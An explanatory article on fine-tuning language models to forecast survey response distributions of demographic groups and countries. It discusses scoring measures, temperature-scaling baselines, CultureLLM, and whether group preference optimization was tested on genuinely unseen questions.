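# Do language models fine-tuned on a group's survey answers predict its answers to new questions?

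## What counts as predicting a group's answers to unseen questions?

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Researchers have recently tried to forecast surveys with such models. They give the model a survey question, name a group of people, and compare the model's probabilities for the answer options with the shares of the group that chose them. Surveys are slow and costly, so even a rough forecast could help a pollster test a questionnaire before fielding it. Naming the group in the prompt has had limited success, so several teams have trained models further on real survey results. The most important test uses questions missing from that training, because a model that still forecasts the group's answers may have learned something about the group beyond the answers it was trained on.

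Predicting a group's answers to a question means predicting its response distribution, the share of the group that gives each answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, which asked its panel how being Asian affects a person's chances of getting ahead in the United States. Among white respondents, about 5% said it helps a lot, 21% that it helps a little, 24% that it hurts a little, 3% that it hurts a lot and 47% that it does neither; 1% refused to answer. A model that predicted only the most popular answer would miss that the remaining respondents split almost evenly between saying it helps and saying it hurts.

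Researchers get a forecast by giving the model the question with lettered options and recording the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, illustrate this with a Pew question on how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, from "a great deal" (A) to "not at all" (D). They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to answer as a Democrat. The logarithms of its probabilities were −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising *e* to these powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers below 0.000002. Dividing each by their sum gives a predicted distribution of 55% for A, 45% for B and almost nothing for C and D.

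In Pew's 2017 survey, 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans answered "a great deal", according to Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017). The model's figure for Democrats was about twelve points too high. Its worse fault is probably that it left the lower half of the scale empty. Santurkar and colleagues found that this model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people's answers are spread out even on contentious topics.

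### Prompting and fine-tuning

The gun example is a case of zero-shot prompting, in which an untuned model is told the group but given no example answers. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of naming the group: an already answered question about party or religion, a first-person line of biography, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how someone from a given country would respond. The answers moved towards those of the named country, sometimes much too far. When the team asked a model from the AI company Anthropic to answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, it put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable". Few-shot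 prompting also leaves the model unchanged, but adds some of the group's real answers to other questions to the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the model. It continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, here pairs of a question and a group together with the group's response distribution. Suh and colleagues adjust the model so as to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all such pairs:

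KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group that chose option i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is large when many people chose an option to which the model gave almost no probability, as with C and D above. Some other teams train only on the most popular answer, which discards the rest of the distribution.

Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than training all of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8, the setting that Suh and colleagues chose, needs 65,536, or 0.4% as many. But a model with 32 layers and two corrected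 matrices per layer still has about four million trainable numbers, while Suh and colleagues' dataset has about 70,000 pairs of group and response distribution, so the size of the correction does not rule out memorisation.

### The surveys

OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 rounds, or waves, of Pew's American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits this panel of about 10,000 people through a random sample of home addresses and weights the answers to correct for who takes part. The full dataset covers 60 demographic groups. Later work mostly uses a subset of 500 questions on which groups often disagree, with 22 groups such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes above $100,000. Each group is defined by one trait, so a white Republican from the South belongs to three of them. Because the subset's questions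 were selected for disagreement, it is a better test of knowledge about groups than an average poll, but scores on it may not carry over to ordinary questions.

Some survey items don't concern morals or politics. OpinionQA includes questions about how many of the guns in their home people keep loaded and whether they trust their spouse with money. A model could predict such answers from facts about how different people live, without representing what they value.

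GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, does for countries what OpinionQA does for American groups. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs and values and how they change. Each country's answer distribution pools everyone who answered there. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification hides disagreement inside the country.

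Suh and colleagues' SubPOP collection has 3,229 training questions from waves of Pew's American Trends Panel that OpinionQA does not use. It also includes 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, run by the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, as an outside check on models trained on Pew data.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose that a group answers a four-option question 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (invented figures) and that a model predicts the 55%, 45%, 0%, 0% of the gun example. Wasserstein distance treats the options as evenly spaced points on a line and measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options there is a shortcut through running totals:

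W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

F_P(i) is the total share that distribution P places on options 1 to i. The group's running totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100%, and the model's are 55, 100, 100 and 100%. The gaps between them are 0.15, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, which add up to 0.55. Santurkar and colleagues divide this sum by N − 1, the largest distance possible with N options, and subtract the result from one to get a similarity score. With four options, the normalized distance is 0.55 / 3 = 0.183, and the similarity is 0.817.

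The other common measure rests on Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Papers often report "1−JSD", but "JSD" can mean either the divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Durmus and colleagues subtract the distance. In the example, one minus the distance is 0.59 and one minus the divergence is 0.83, so figures from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same measure.

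| Prediction for a group that answers 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | Wasserstein | Divided by N − 1 | 1 − JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 45 / 0 / 0 (the gun example) | 0.55 | 0.183 | 0.59 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (uniform guess) | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.80 |
| 35 / 30 / 20 / 15 (a gentle slope) | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.93 |

The uniform guess scores better than the model on both measures, though it contains no information about the group. The model correctly predicted the group's most popular answer and which way the group leaned, and it scores worse only because it was overconfident.

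Unlike Jensen–Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answer options into account. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of "a fair amount" and 3 for a prediction of "not at all", while Jensen–Shannon divergence scores both as complete misses. Jensen–Shannon divergence makes more sense for GlobalOpinionQA, where many questions have options without any natural order.

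Some answer options don't fit on a scale. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance calculation and place a final hedging option at the midpoint of the others. That rule would put "neither helps nor hurts", in the question about Asian Americans, at 2.5, between "helps a little" and "hurts a little". If a model wrongly moved the whole 47% to those two neighbours, the distance would count it as a move of only half a step.

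A raw distance means little without something to compare it with. One of the two reference points Suh and colleagues give is the uniform guess, which shows how a forecast scores with no information. Its distance averages 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on their General Social Survey questions. (They print the formula without the division by N − 1, but averages this low fit the divided version better.) An overconfident model can do worse than the uniform guess, so these averages are not upper limits.

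The other reference point is the floor that sampling noise sets on the error. Suh and colleagues estimate it by drawing respondents from the group at random, with replacement, to form a sample as large as the original, and measuring how far its answers lie from the original ones. The average distance over 1,000 repetitions is 0.031 on OpinionQA and 0.033 on the General Social Survey. Even a perfect forecast of the population would miss the sample's answers by about this much, and two independently drawn samples would lie somewhat further apart. The floor is higher for smaller groups. On OpinionQA it is 0.012 for white respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of the respondents in one wave. Margins of error also grow as groups get smaller. In Pew Research Center's *Combined Final Topline* (2017) for its gun survey, the margin is 2.8 percentage points for all 3,930 respondents and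 4.8 for the 1,269 gun owners.

Neither number shows whether a forecast depends on the group. Testing that would also require the score of a forecaster who gives every group the national average. That score would probably be hard to beat. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 groups was closer to the national distribution than any of the nine language models they examined was.

### How new is an unseen question?

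Researchers use the word "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty. The weakest test uses a new group but the same questions. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train on some of the 22 OpinionQA groups and test on the others, and the groups share their survey questions. A method can therefore see how, say, moderates and Protestants answered a question before predicting conservatives' answers to it. Averaging the known groups' answers should already give a fairly accurate prediction. Success shows that the method can place a new group among familiar ones, but not that it can predict answers to new questions.

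Setting aside random questions for every group is a stricter test than setting aside only the test group's answers, because the model can't learn from other groups' answers to the same questions. However, surveys contain related questions, so random splits mostly measure prediction within familiar subject matter. For example, Pew Research Center asked how much legal and illegal access to guns each contribute to gun violence, and a random split can easily put one question in training and the other in the test. Pew found that 53% of adults thought illegal access contributes a great deal and 32% a fair amount. Gun owners and non-owners largely agreed about illegal access but agreed much less about legal access. A model that copied the answers on illegal access would therefore predict a plausible overall pattern for legal access but miss the difference between the two groups.

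Leaving a whole topic out of the training data removes near-duplicates of the test questions. If a model learns from questions on religion and the economy and then correctly predicts a group's views on guns, something has carried over from one issue to another. But it is hard to say where a topic ends. Researchers often divide topics by survey wave, since Pew usually builds each wave around a theme, but the themes overlap. Santurkar and colleagues note that both the 2017 gun wave and a 2021 wave on political views contain questions about guns. What carries over also may not come from the survey data. Pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, has already exposed the model to many descriptions of what Republicans and Democrats think about guns, and fine-tuning may only make that information easier to bring out.

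A new survey family changes the institution, wording, respondents and weighting at once. A model fine-tuned on Pew surveys that does well on the General Social Survey has learned more than Pew's house style. But the subject matter can stay the same. Both surveys include questions about confidence in the military, for instance, and Suh and colleagues found that the two sets of questions overlap when mapped by text similarity. A familiar topic in a new survey may well be easier than a new topic in a familiar survey, so the order of difficulty is only rough here. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests on new questions, new countries and a separate survey, which at least allows a comparison within one study.

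In all of these tests, researchers can keep a question out of the fine-tuning data, but they usually cannot remove it from the pretraining data. The Axios article with the Democratic and Republican figures on legal gun access dates from 2017, so the answer may be in the training data of any model trained on web text since then. Only a question that pollsters wrote and fielded after the model's training data ends rules this out. But a new question can be an old one reworded, and a wrong prediction is hard to interpret because the group's opinion may have shifted with events after that date.

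A model could pass the harder tests without learning the group's framework, a small set of underlying commitments from which the group's answers on many issues follow. That is only the most ambitious explanation of its success. In the table above, going from 55 / 45 / 0 / 0 to 35 / 30 / 20 / 15 cuts the distance from 0.183 to 0.050, and a model could make that change for every group just by spreading its answers the way survey respondents tend to. This general gain would remain even if the model ignored which group the prompt names. A group-specific gain depends on the prompt naming the right group, but it too could come from many separate associations between groups and issues, or from training questions that resemble the test questions. Accuracy on held-out questions can distinguish these explanations only if one also knows exactly what the researchers held out and how much accuracy the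 model loses when the prompt names the wrong group.

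## What happens when a model is trained on one group alone?

The most direct design is to fine-tune a copy of a language model on one group's answers and then ask it other questions. The prompt doesn't need to name the group, because the training data contain nobody else's answers. For the same reason, the model can't draw on a similar group's answer to a test question. The drawback is that one group supplies little data. Its answers to 50 four-option questions come to only 150 independent numbers. Much recent work, including that of Suh and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues, trains one model on many groups, and tests of the one-group design on new survey questions are scarce.

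### Fifteen questions per group

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues used per-group fine-tuning as a baseline for a method of their own. For each group, they trained a separate copy of the model to minimise

L = −E[log q(r | x)]

Here x is one of the group's training questions, r is an answer sampled in proportion to how often the group gave it, and q(r | x) is the model's probability for that answer. If 43% of a group answers "a great deal", that answer appears in about 43% of the training examples for the question. Averaged over many draws, the loss for one question is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the group that gave answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions plus the entropy of the group's answers. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is smallest when the model's distribution equals the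 group's. Training on single sampled answers therefore pushes the model towards the whole distribution.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model tuned to follow instructions, on 15 questions per group, and Llama2-13B-chat on 20. The numbers were this low because the models' context windows limited how many examples fit in the few-shot prompt, and the team gave every method the same number. No copy was trained on any group's answers to the remaining questions. Fifteen questions are only 3% of the 500 in the OpinionQA subset, so the training set was much less likely to contain near-duplicates of the remaining questions than if it had included most of the 500.

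Per-group fine-tuning beat prompting on both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, but prompting was a weak baseline. On OpinionQA, the untuned Alpaca scored about as well as a uniform guess and the untuned Llama 2 scored worse, and adding example answers to the prompt lowered the scores further. Zhao and colleagues also added a small layer to each group's model and trained it to score the answer options. This did worse than fine-tuning, perhaps because it overfitted the few examples.

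When the team fine-tuned Llama2-13B on more questions for Nigeria, the gains were steady but small. Their own method, which adds a separate preference module to the language model, improved much faster, with fewer than ten examples. Unlike a single-group model, though, that module had already been trained on other groups' answers to the same survey, which gave it an advantage. The result is mainly of historical interest because both base models date from 2023. It also covers fine-tuning on only a handful of questions, so it doesn't show the most that one group's data could achieve.

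Zhao and colleagues did not compare the per-group models with each other, only with prompting and other training methods. Their results therefore don't separate what the Nigerian model learned about Nigerian answers from what it learned about survey answers in general. Testing the Nigerian model on Egyptian answers, and the Egyptian model on Nigerian ones, would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to Nigeria.

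### Models of national cultures

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at a cost of about six dollars each. They identified cultures by language and chose one or two countries to represent each, so "Arabic" is an average of Jordan and Iraq, and "Spanish" an average of Mexico and Argentina. They selected 50 of the 294 questions in the World Values Survey and gave each a single answer per culture. For example, the training answer on whether men make better political leaders than women was "disagree" for the English model and "strongly agree" for the Arabic one. Some of the questions are not about values. Seven are about how often things like robbery and street violence happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, and nine are about the conduct of elections, such as whether officials count votes fairly.

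Training on the original 50 examples alone improved some tasks and harmed others, so the team used GPT-4 to reword each question and swap in synonyms, which produced about 500 variants. Some rewording was inaccurate. In one variant, a question about making one's parents proud became one about bringing them "vanity". Adding the variants still improved most tasks. Since each variant keeps the original answer, the variants contain no new information about the culture. They probably helped the model learn the same 50 answers more firmly, or made it better at handling different wordings.

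The team then tested the models on 59 datasets containing 68,607 texts, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence was offensive, hateful or spam. On average, the models scored 8.1% higher than the untuned GPT-3.5 on F1, which combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. None of these texts is a survey question, and some have little to do with the culture in question. One of the Korean model's datasets, for example, consists of English-language Reddit posts. The team could have tested whether the Korean model predicted Korean answers by using any of the 244 World Values Survey questions left out of the training set.

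The closest test to new survey questions used 65 open-ended questions that GPT-4 wrote from the survey's topics. Google's Gemini Pro compared the tuned and untuned models' answers and picked the one that better matched the culture. The tuned model won more often in eight of nine cultures. No respondents from these cultures had answered the questions, so the result shows only that the tuned models' answers better fit Gemini's representation of each culture. Gemini may also have favored direct answers. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 tended to discuss several perspectives and call for respect, while the tuned models usually gave a clear opinion. The Korean model won by the largest margin, although the classification tests had found no obvious improvement for Korean.

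A later replication, *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), made the comparison between cultures that the original lacked. The team trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures on the same kind of World Values Survey data, and ran every culture's model on every culture's offensive-language tests. If each model had learned something particular to its culture, it should have been the best of the ten on that culture's tests. For each culture, the team divided the F1 of that culture's own model by the best model's F1, then averaged the ten ratios. The average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.76, so a model trained on a different culture was often considerably better.

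Gemma-2-9B reached 0.81 on this measure and Qwen-2.5-7B reached 0.92. Qwen's higher ratio doesn't establish that it learned the differences between cultures, because ten identical models would score 1. A low ratio is evidence against group-specific learning, but a high ratio can mean either that each model fits its own culture or that the models hardly differ.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that improvement came partly from a drop in invalid responses, such as those that were nonsensical or ignored the instructions. Training cut the share of invalid responses from 20.1% to 14.7% for the base Llama model, and its average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. The instruction-tuned version's invalid responses fell further, from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its answers became less accurate overall, with average F1 falling from 30.0 to 28.0.

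CultureLLM's results are weak evidence either way about whether a single-culture model can predict answers to unseen survey questions, because classifying insults is a different task. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected both value questionnaires and judgments about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants' questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in a given situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model could therefore reproduce a country's questionnaire answers perfectly and still misjudge what people there find offensive.

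### One model of the American public

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests new survey questions with a single group, American adults as a whole. Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model from 2024, on OpinionQA, which has 1,506 questions by Jo's count. A typical question asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. In the survey, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done.

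The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, summed over all training questions. Zhao and colleagues estimated this quantity by sampling answers, while Jo computes it from the full distribution. Jo split the questions at random, regardless of topic, into 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. That leaves about 226 test questions, many of which are probably related to some of the 1,054 or so training questions.

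The most useful part of the study is temperature scaling, a baseline that involves no fine-tuning. It divides the model's raw scores for the answer options, the logits, by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution. With τ = 10, the Democratic gun forecast of 55 / 45 / 0 / 0 becomes about 40 / 39 / 11 / 10. Its normalized distance from the invented group that answers 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 falls from 0.183 to 0.032, though the scaling adds no information about the group. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, so it can't correct a model that ranks an unpopular answer first.

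Jo tried two versions. One uses the single temperature that works best on average across the training questions. The other uses the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the true answers to every question, including the test questions.

| Model | Survey answers needed | Questions averaged | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | All | 0.22 |
| Untuned, one temperature | Training questions | All | 0.17 |
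| Untuned, best temperature per question | Every question | All | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned | Training questions | Training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Training questions | Test | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning lowered the distance on new questions by 0.09, from 0.22 to 0.13. Applying a single temperature to every question lowered it by 0.05, from 0.22 to 0.17, or about 56% of that reduction. Because these figures have only two decimals, the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 67%. The 0.22 and 0.17 are also averages over the whole dataset, while the 0.13 covers only the test questions. A random test set of this size should resemble the whole dataset, so it is fair to say that the temperature achieved roughly half the reduction from fine-tuning.

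Even the score of 0.17 may reflect very little knowledge of public opinion. In Suh and colleagues' study, a uniform guess had an average distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA questions. Jo gives no uniform baseline and doesn't state whether the distances are divided by N − 1, and the two studies use different questions and groups, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. If the two studies' distances are on the same scale, the untuned model did worse than a uniform guess, and the single temperature mostly brought it up to that level.

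Jo concludes that fine-tuning beat the temperature methods. It clearly beat using a single temperature, but setting the temperature separately for each question gave a slightly lower average, 0.11 against 0.13 for fine-tuning. The per-question method can't be used for forecasting because it needs the answers in advance. Still, its result suggests that the untuned model often ranked the options sensibly and was wrong mainly about how strongly to favour its top-ranked option. Some of what looks like newly learned opinion after fine-tuning could be a correction to that strength on each question.

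The other half of the gain, about 0.04, must involve changes that a single temperature can't make. The model may have learned what Americans think. It may also have learned that respondents tend to prefer certain positions on a scale, or lost a habit of favouring particular letters. Either of the last two changes would improve forecasts for almost any group of survey respondents. We can't tell from Jo's figures how much each contributed.

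Training can bring a model's answers closer to the real distribution while making them less varied. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) pooled respondents from twelve countries, trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. The models gave one answer for each respondent, based on a short description, and Ziaei compared the distribution of these answers with the real one. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 improved from a distance of 0.69 to 0.55. (These distances are not on Jo's scale.) But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human figure, so the improvement came from a shift in where the answers fell on the scale.

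Unlike Ziaei, Jo trained directly on full response distributions, which penalises bunching. Both results concern gains that need not depend on the group. A model can make such gains by becoming less overconfident, as with temperature scaling, or by shifting its answers towards the options that respondents commonly choose. Ziaei's accuracy figures show how large the second kind of gain can be. Always giving each question's most popular answer, whatever the respondent's country, was correct 52.6% of the time. Two fine-tuned versions of the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B were correct 52.9% and 53.0% of the time, up from 38.4% before training.

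Jo ran a second experiment on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." Here the model had to produce answers instead of assigning probabilities to a given list. Jo measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Fine-tuning reduced this distance by 0.14 on training questions but only 0.07 on new ones. In the survey experiment, it reduced the distance by 0.10 on training questions and 0.09 on test questions. The comparison is rough because Jo trained on 70% of the survey questions and only 10% of the game-show ones. Still, the results fit the idea that much of the survey gain comes from habits that apply to any multiple-choice question, and that knowledge of what people would name is harder to transfer to new questions.

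### From one topic to another

Jo's last survey experiment left out whole topics. OpinionQA was too small for this, so Jo collected more of Pew's American Trends Panel surveys from 2016 to 2019, plus questions about COVID-19 from 2020. Jo used only a few years of surveys to limit the effect of opinions changing over time. Jo sorted the questions into eight topics: COVID-19, the environment, gender, politics, religion, trust in institutions, technology (mainly AI and large technology companies), and the culture surrounding technology, such as online dating and parents' control over children's devices. Jo then trained a model on each topic and tested it on the others.

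The fine-tuned model was closer to the survey than the untuned one in all but one of the combinations. The largest improvements were from COVID-19 to trust, from politics to trust, and from technology to the culture surrounding it.

Jo's explanation is that opinions on these topics are related. The pandemic affected trust in institutions, people's trust often follows their politics, and attitudes to technology companies are probably related to attitudes to online dating or social media. If so, a model trained on Americans' answers about COVID-19 also learns something about how they view institutions, which helps it predict their answers about trust. The largest gains support this explanation, since the topics in all three pairs are plausibly related.

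Alternatively, training on any topic may teach the model to give better-shaped distributions. This would more easily explain why almost every combination improved, including pairs with no obvious connection. The temperature baseline makes this explanation more plausible, because it involves no subject matter and still achieved about half of the gain in the random split. The explanation could also account for some of the largest improvements. Two of the three largest are on trust, where the untuned model may have been worst and had the most to gain. Questions about trust may also share their answer scales with questions about COVID-19 and politics.

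A third possibility, between these two, is that the model carries over answers from similar questions rather than drawing on a general connection between political views and trust. Pew's topics overlap, and Jo points out that some questions about religion explicitly mention politics or gender.

The heatmap compares each fine-tuned model only with the untuned one, so it doesn't show which of these interpretations is right. Comparing with the temperature-scaled model would remove the part of each gain that comes from flattening alone. A stronger control would be to train a model on the COVID-19 questions after shuffling their response distributions, so that each question has another question's answers. If trust forecasts still improved almost as much, the relation between the topics could not be the main reason.

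Neither control would show whether the model had learned anything about a particular group. Jo's data have no group labels, and the only target is the American public as a whole. There is no second model, trained on Canadians or Republicans, to compare it with. To identify what is specific to Americans, researchers need several groups and a way to separate general improvement from group-specific improvement.

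Another reason for caution is that Jo's workshop paper covers only one model, with a billion parameters. A larger model might start with better-calibrated answers or draw on more knowledge about how opinions are connected. The survey-trained model also did worse than the untuned one in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo shows from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

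## How does group preference optimization work, and were its test questions new?

Zhao and colleagues presented group preference optimization (GPO) in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPO trains on many groups and then predicts the answers of other groups from a few examples, unlike Jo's model of the American public. It scored clearly higher than per-group fine-tuning, which served as a baseline. It was tested on new groups, but probably not on new questions.

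GPO leaves the language model unchanged, so it is not fine-tuning in the strict sense. The language model only converts text into numbers, and a second, much smaller network predicts the group's answers.

### From a few answers to a forecast

GPO first runs each question through the language model once per answer option, with that option added after the question. The model computes an internal vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and GPO averages these vectors over the whole text to get an embedding. A question with four options therefore yields four embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so two questions about gun laws should lie closer together than a question about gun laws and one about online dating.

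GPO then pairs each embedding with the share of a group that chose the option. When asked about legal gun access, 43% of Democrats answered "a great deal", so their pair is the embedding of that question and answer, x, and y = 0.43. For Republicans, x is the same and y is 0.15. The pairs don't include the group's name, so the small network can tell groups apart only by their answers.

The network is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model. Each training step has four parts:

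1. GPO picks one of the training groups at random.
2. It picks a random number m, between 10 and 100 in the experiments, and draws m of the group's pairs as context. The remaining pairs are the targets.
3. The network receives the context pairs complete with their shares, and the target embeddings with a zero in place of each share.
4. GPO adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions for the targets closer to the true shares.

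All options of a question fall on the same side of the split, because otherwise three known shares would reveal the fourth. Zhao and colleagues write the objective as

L(θ) = E [ Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₘ) ]

The sum runs over the targets, from i = m + 1 to n, where n is the number of pairs in the group's dataset. E is the average over the random choices of group and m, and θ stands for the network's weights. Training maximizes L, which means raising the probability the network gives to the true shares of the hidden answers. The formula treats the targets as independent of each other given the context. The team also tried modelling how the targets depend on each other and found no noticeable improvement. Repeating these steps over many groups and splits trains the network to predict the rest of a group's answers from a few known ones.

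The order of the examples should not affect the forecast, so GPO leaves out the position signals that a language model uses to track word order. Without these signals, the network could not match each share to its embedding, so GPO joins the two into a single token. A mask lets the context tokens all influence one another, while each target draws on the context but not on other targets. As a result, the forecast for a question doesn't depend on the order of the examples or on which other questions GPO is forecasting at the same time. On GlobalOpinionQA, this design scored between 0.018 and 0.038 higher than a standard transformer that processes the examples in order.

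The network gives each option a raw score. GPO then uses a softmax to turn each question's scores into shares that add up to 100%. The same calculation produced the 55 / 45 / 0 / 0 forecast in the gun example.

For a new group, GPO gives the network the same 15 or 20 answers that per-group fine-tuning used. The network then predicts the group's other answers without further training.

### Results for new groups

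Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on the OpinionQA subset of 22 American groups and 500 questions, and on 14 countries and 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained the network on 40, 60 or 80% of the groups (roughly 9, 13 or 18 groups for OpinionQA) and tested it on the rest.

| Groups used for training | OpinionQA | OpinionQA, with a description of the group | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
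| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.798 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.820 |
| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.799 |

All these results use Alpaca-7B's embeddings. The caption for the last column mentions both datasets, but scores near 0.8 fit only GlobalOpinionQA. The two datasets' scores aren't comparable, because OpinionQA's are one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance and GlobalOpinionQA's are one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

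An OpinionQA score of 0.946 corresponds to a distance of 0.054. Suh and colleagues' average distances were 0.178 for the uniform guess and 0.031 for sampling noise. If those averages hold for Zhao and colleagues' test groups, GPO removed most of the error it could have removed.

Scores on OpinionQA tended to be better when the model was trained on more groups, but this was not consistent on GlobalOpinionQA. The OpinionQA trend is also hard to interpret, because each split has different test groups, and training on 80% of the groups leaves only about four for testing.

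Telling the network which group it was predicting lowered the score by 0.010 to 0.020. The team did this by embedding a short description of the group and attaching it to every pair. They suggest that the network, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge about groups and so can't use an unfamiliar description. This limits what GPO can show about language models' knowledge of particular groups. A language model may have learned in pretraining what Hindus or Republicans tend to believe, but GPO's forecasts use that knowledge only if it is in the embeddings of the questions.

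GPO's strongest competitor on OpinionQA was in-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself for the same task. Each training prompt listed some of a group's response distributions as percentages, followed by another question. The researchers used LoRA to train the model on answers sampled from the group's real distribution for that question. They trained it on the same groups as GPO, then tested it with prompts that gave examples from the test groups in the same format.

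GPO scored 7.1% higher than in-context fine-tuning on OpinionQA, averaged over both language models and all three splits. On GlobalOpinionQA, it scored 8.4% higher than the second-best method. In-context fine-tuning came second there with Llama2-13B-chat and third with Alpaca, and it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

This comparison is fairer than the one with per-group fine-tuning, because both methods learn from other groups' answers. Some of GPO's advantage may still come from the set-up. GPO's network trained directly on the shares, whereas the language model had to learn them from single sampled answers. The network also had up to 100 examples as context during training, while the language model's prompt could fit only 15 or 20.

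### Were the questions new?

The network received only 15 or 20 of each test group's answers as context, so the test questions were new in the sense that it had no access to that group's answers to them. But the groups share their survey questions, and Zhao and colleagues build each group's dataset from the full set. During training, the algorithm randomly splits each group's question-answer pairs into context and targets, so over many splits, every answer from every training group will serve as a target many times.

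The paper describes no set of questions withheld from all groups, so the network had probably already trained on other groups' answers to the test questions. The project's published code could contain such a set without the paper mentioning it.

On this reading, GPO's task resembles recommending films. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for each group and a column for each question. The training groups' rows are full, and the test group's row has 15 filled cells out of 500. A recommender system finds rows that match the test group's filled cells, then uses their values to fill the empty ones. It can do this without any information about the content of the questions.

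An invented example shows how well the training groups' average can predict the test group's answers. On a four-option question, moderates split 52 / 32 / 11 / 5 percent, Protestants 46 / 34 / 13 / 7, Southerners 50 / 32 / 12 / 6 and Democrats 64 / 26 / 8 / 2, for an average of 53 / 31 / 11 / 5. Conservatives, the test group, split 40 / 34 / 16 / 10. The Wasserstein distance between the average and the conservatives' answers is 0.28, or 0.093 when normalized.

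| Forecast for conservatives, who answer 40 / 34 / 16 / 10 | Normalized distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| Average of all four groups: 53 / 31 / 11 / 5 | 0.093 | 0.907 |
| Average of Protestants and Southerners: 48 / 33 / 12.5 / 6.5 | 0.062 | 0.938 |

The average of all four groups halves the error of the uniform guess without using any answers from conservatives. If conservatives' 15 known answers were closest to those of Protestants and Southerners, it would make sense to average only those two groups, which would raise the score to 0.938, within the range of GPO's real scores. The example's figures are chosen so that the uniform guess scores about what it does on the real data, but the other two scores depend entirely on how far apart the invented groups are. The example shows only that a score above 0.9 is possible without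 predicting answers to a question that no group has answered.

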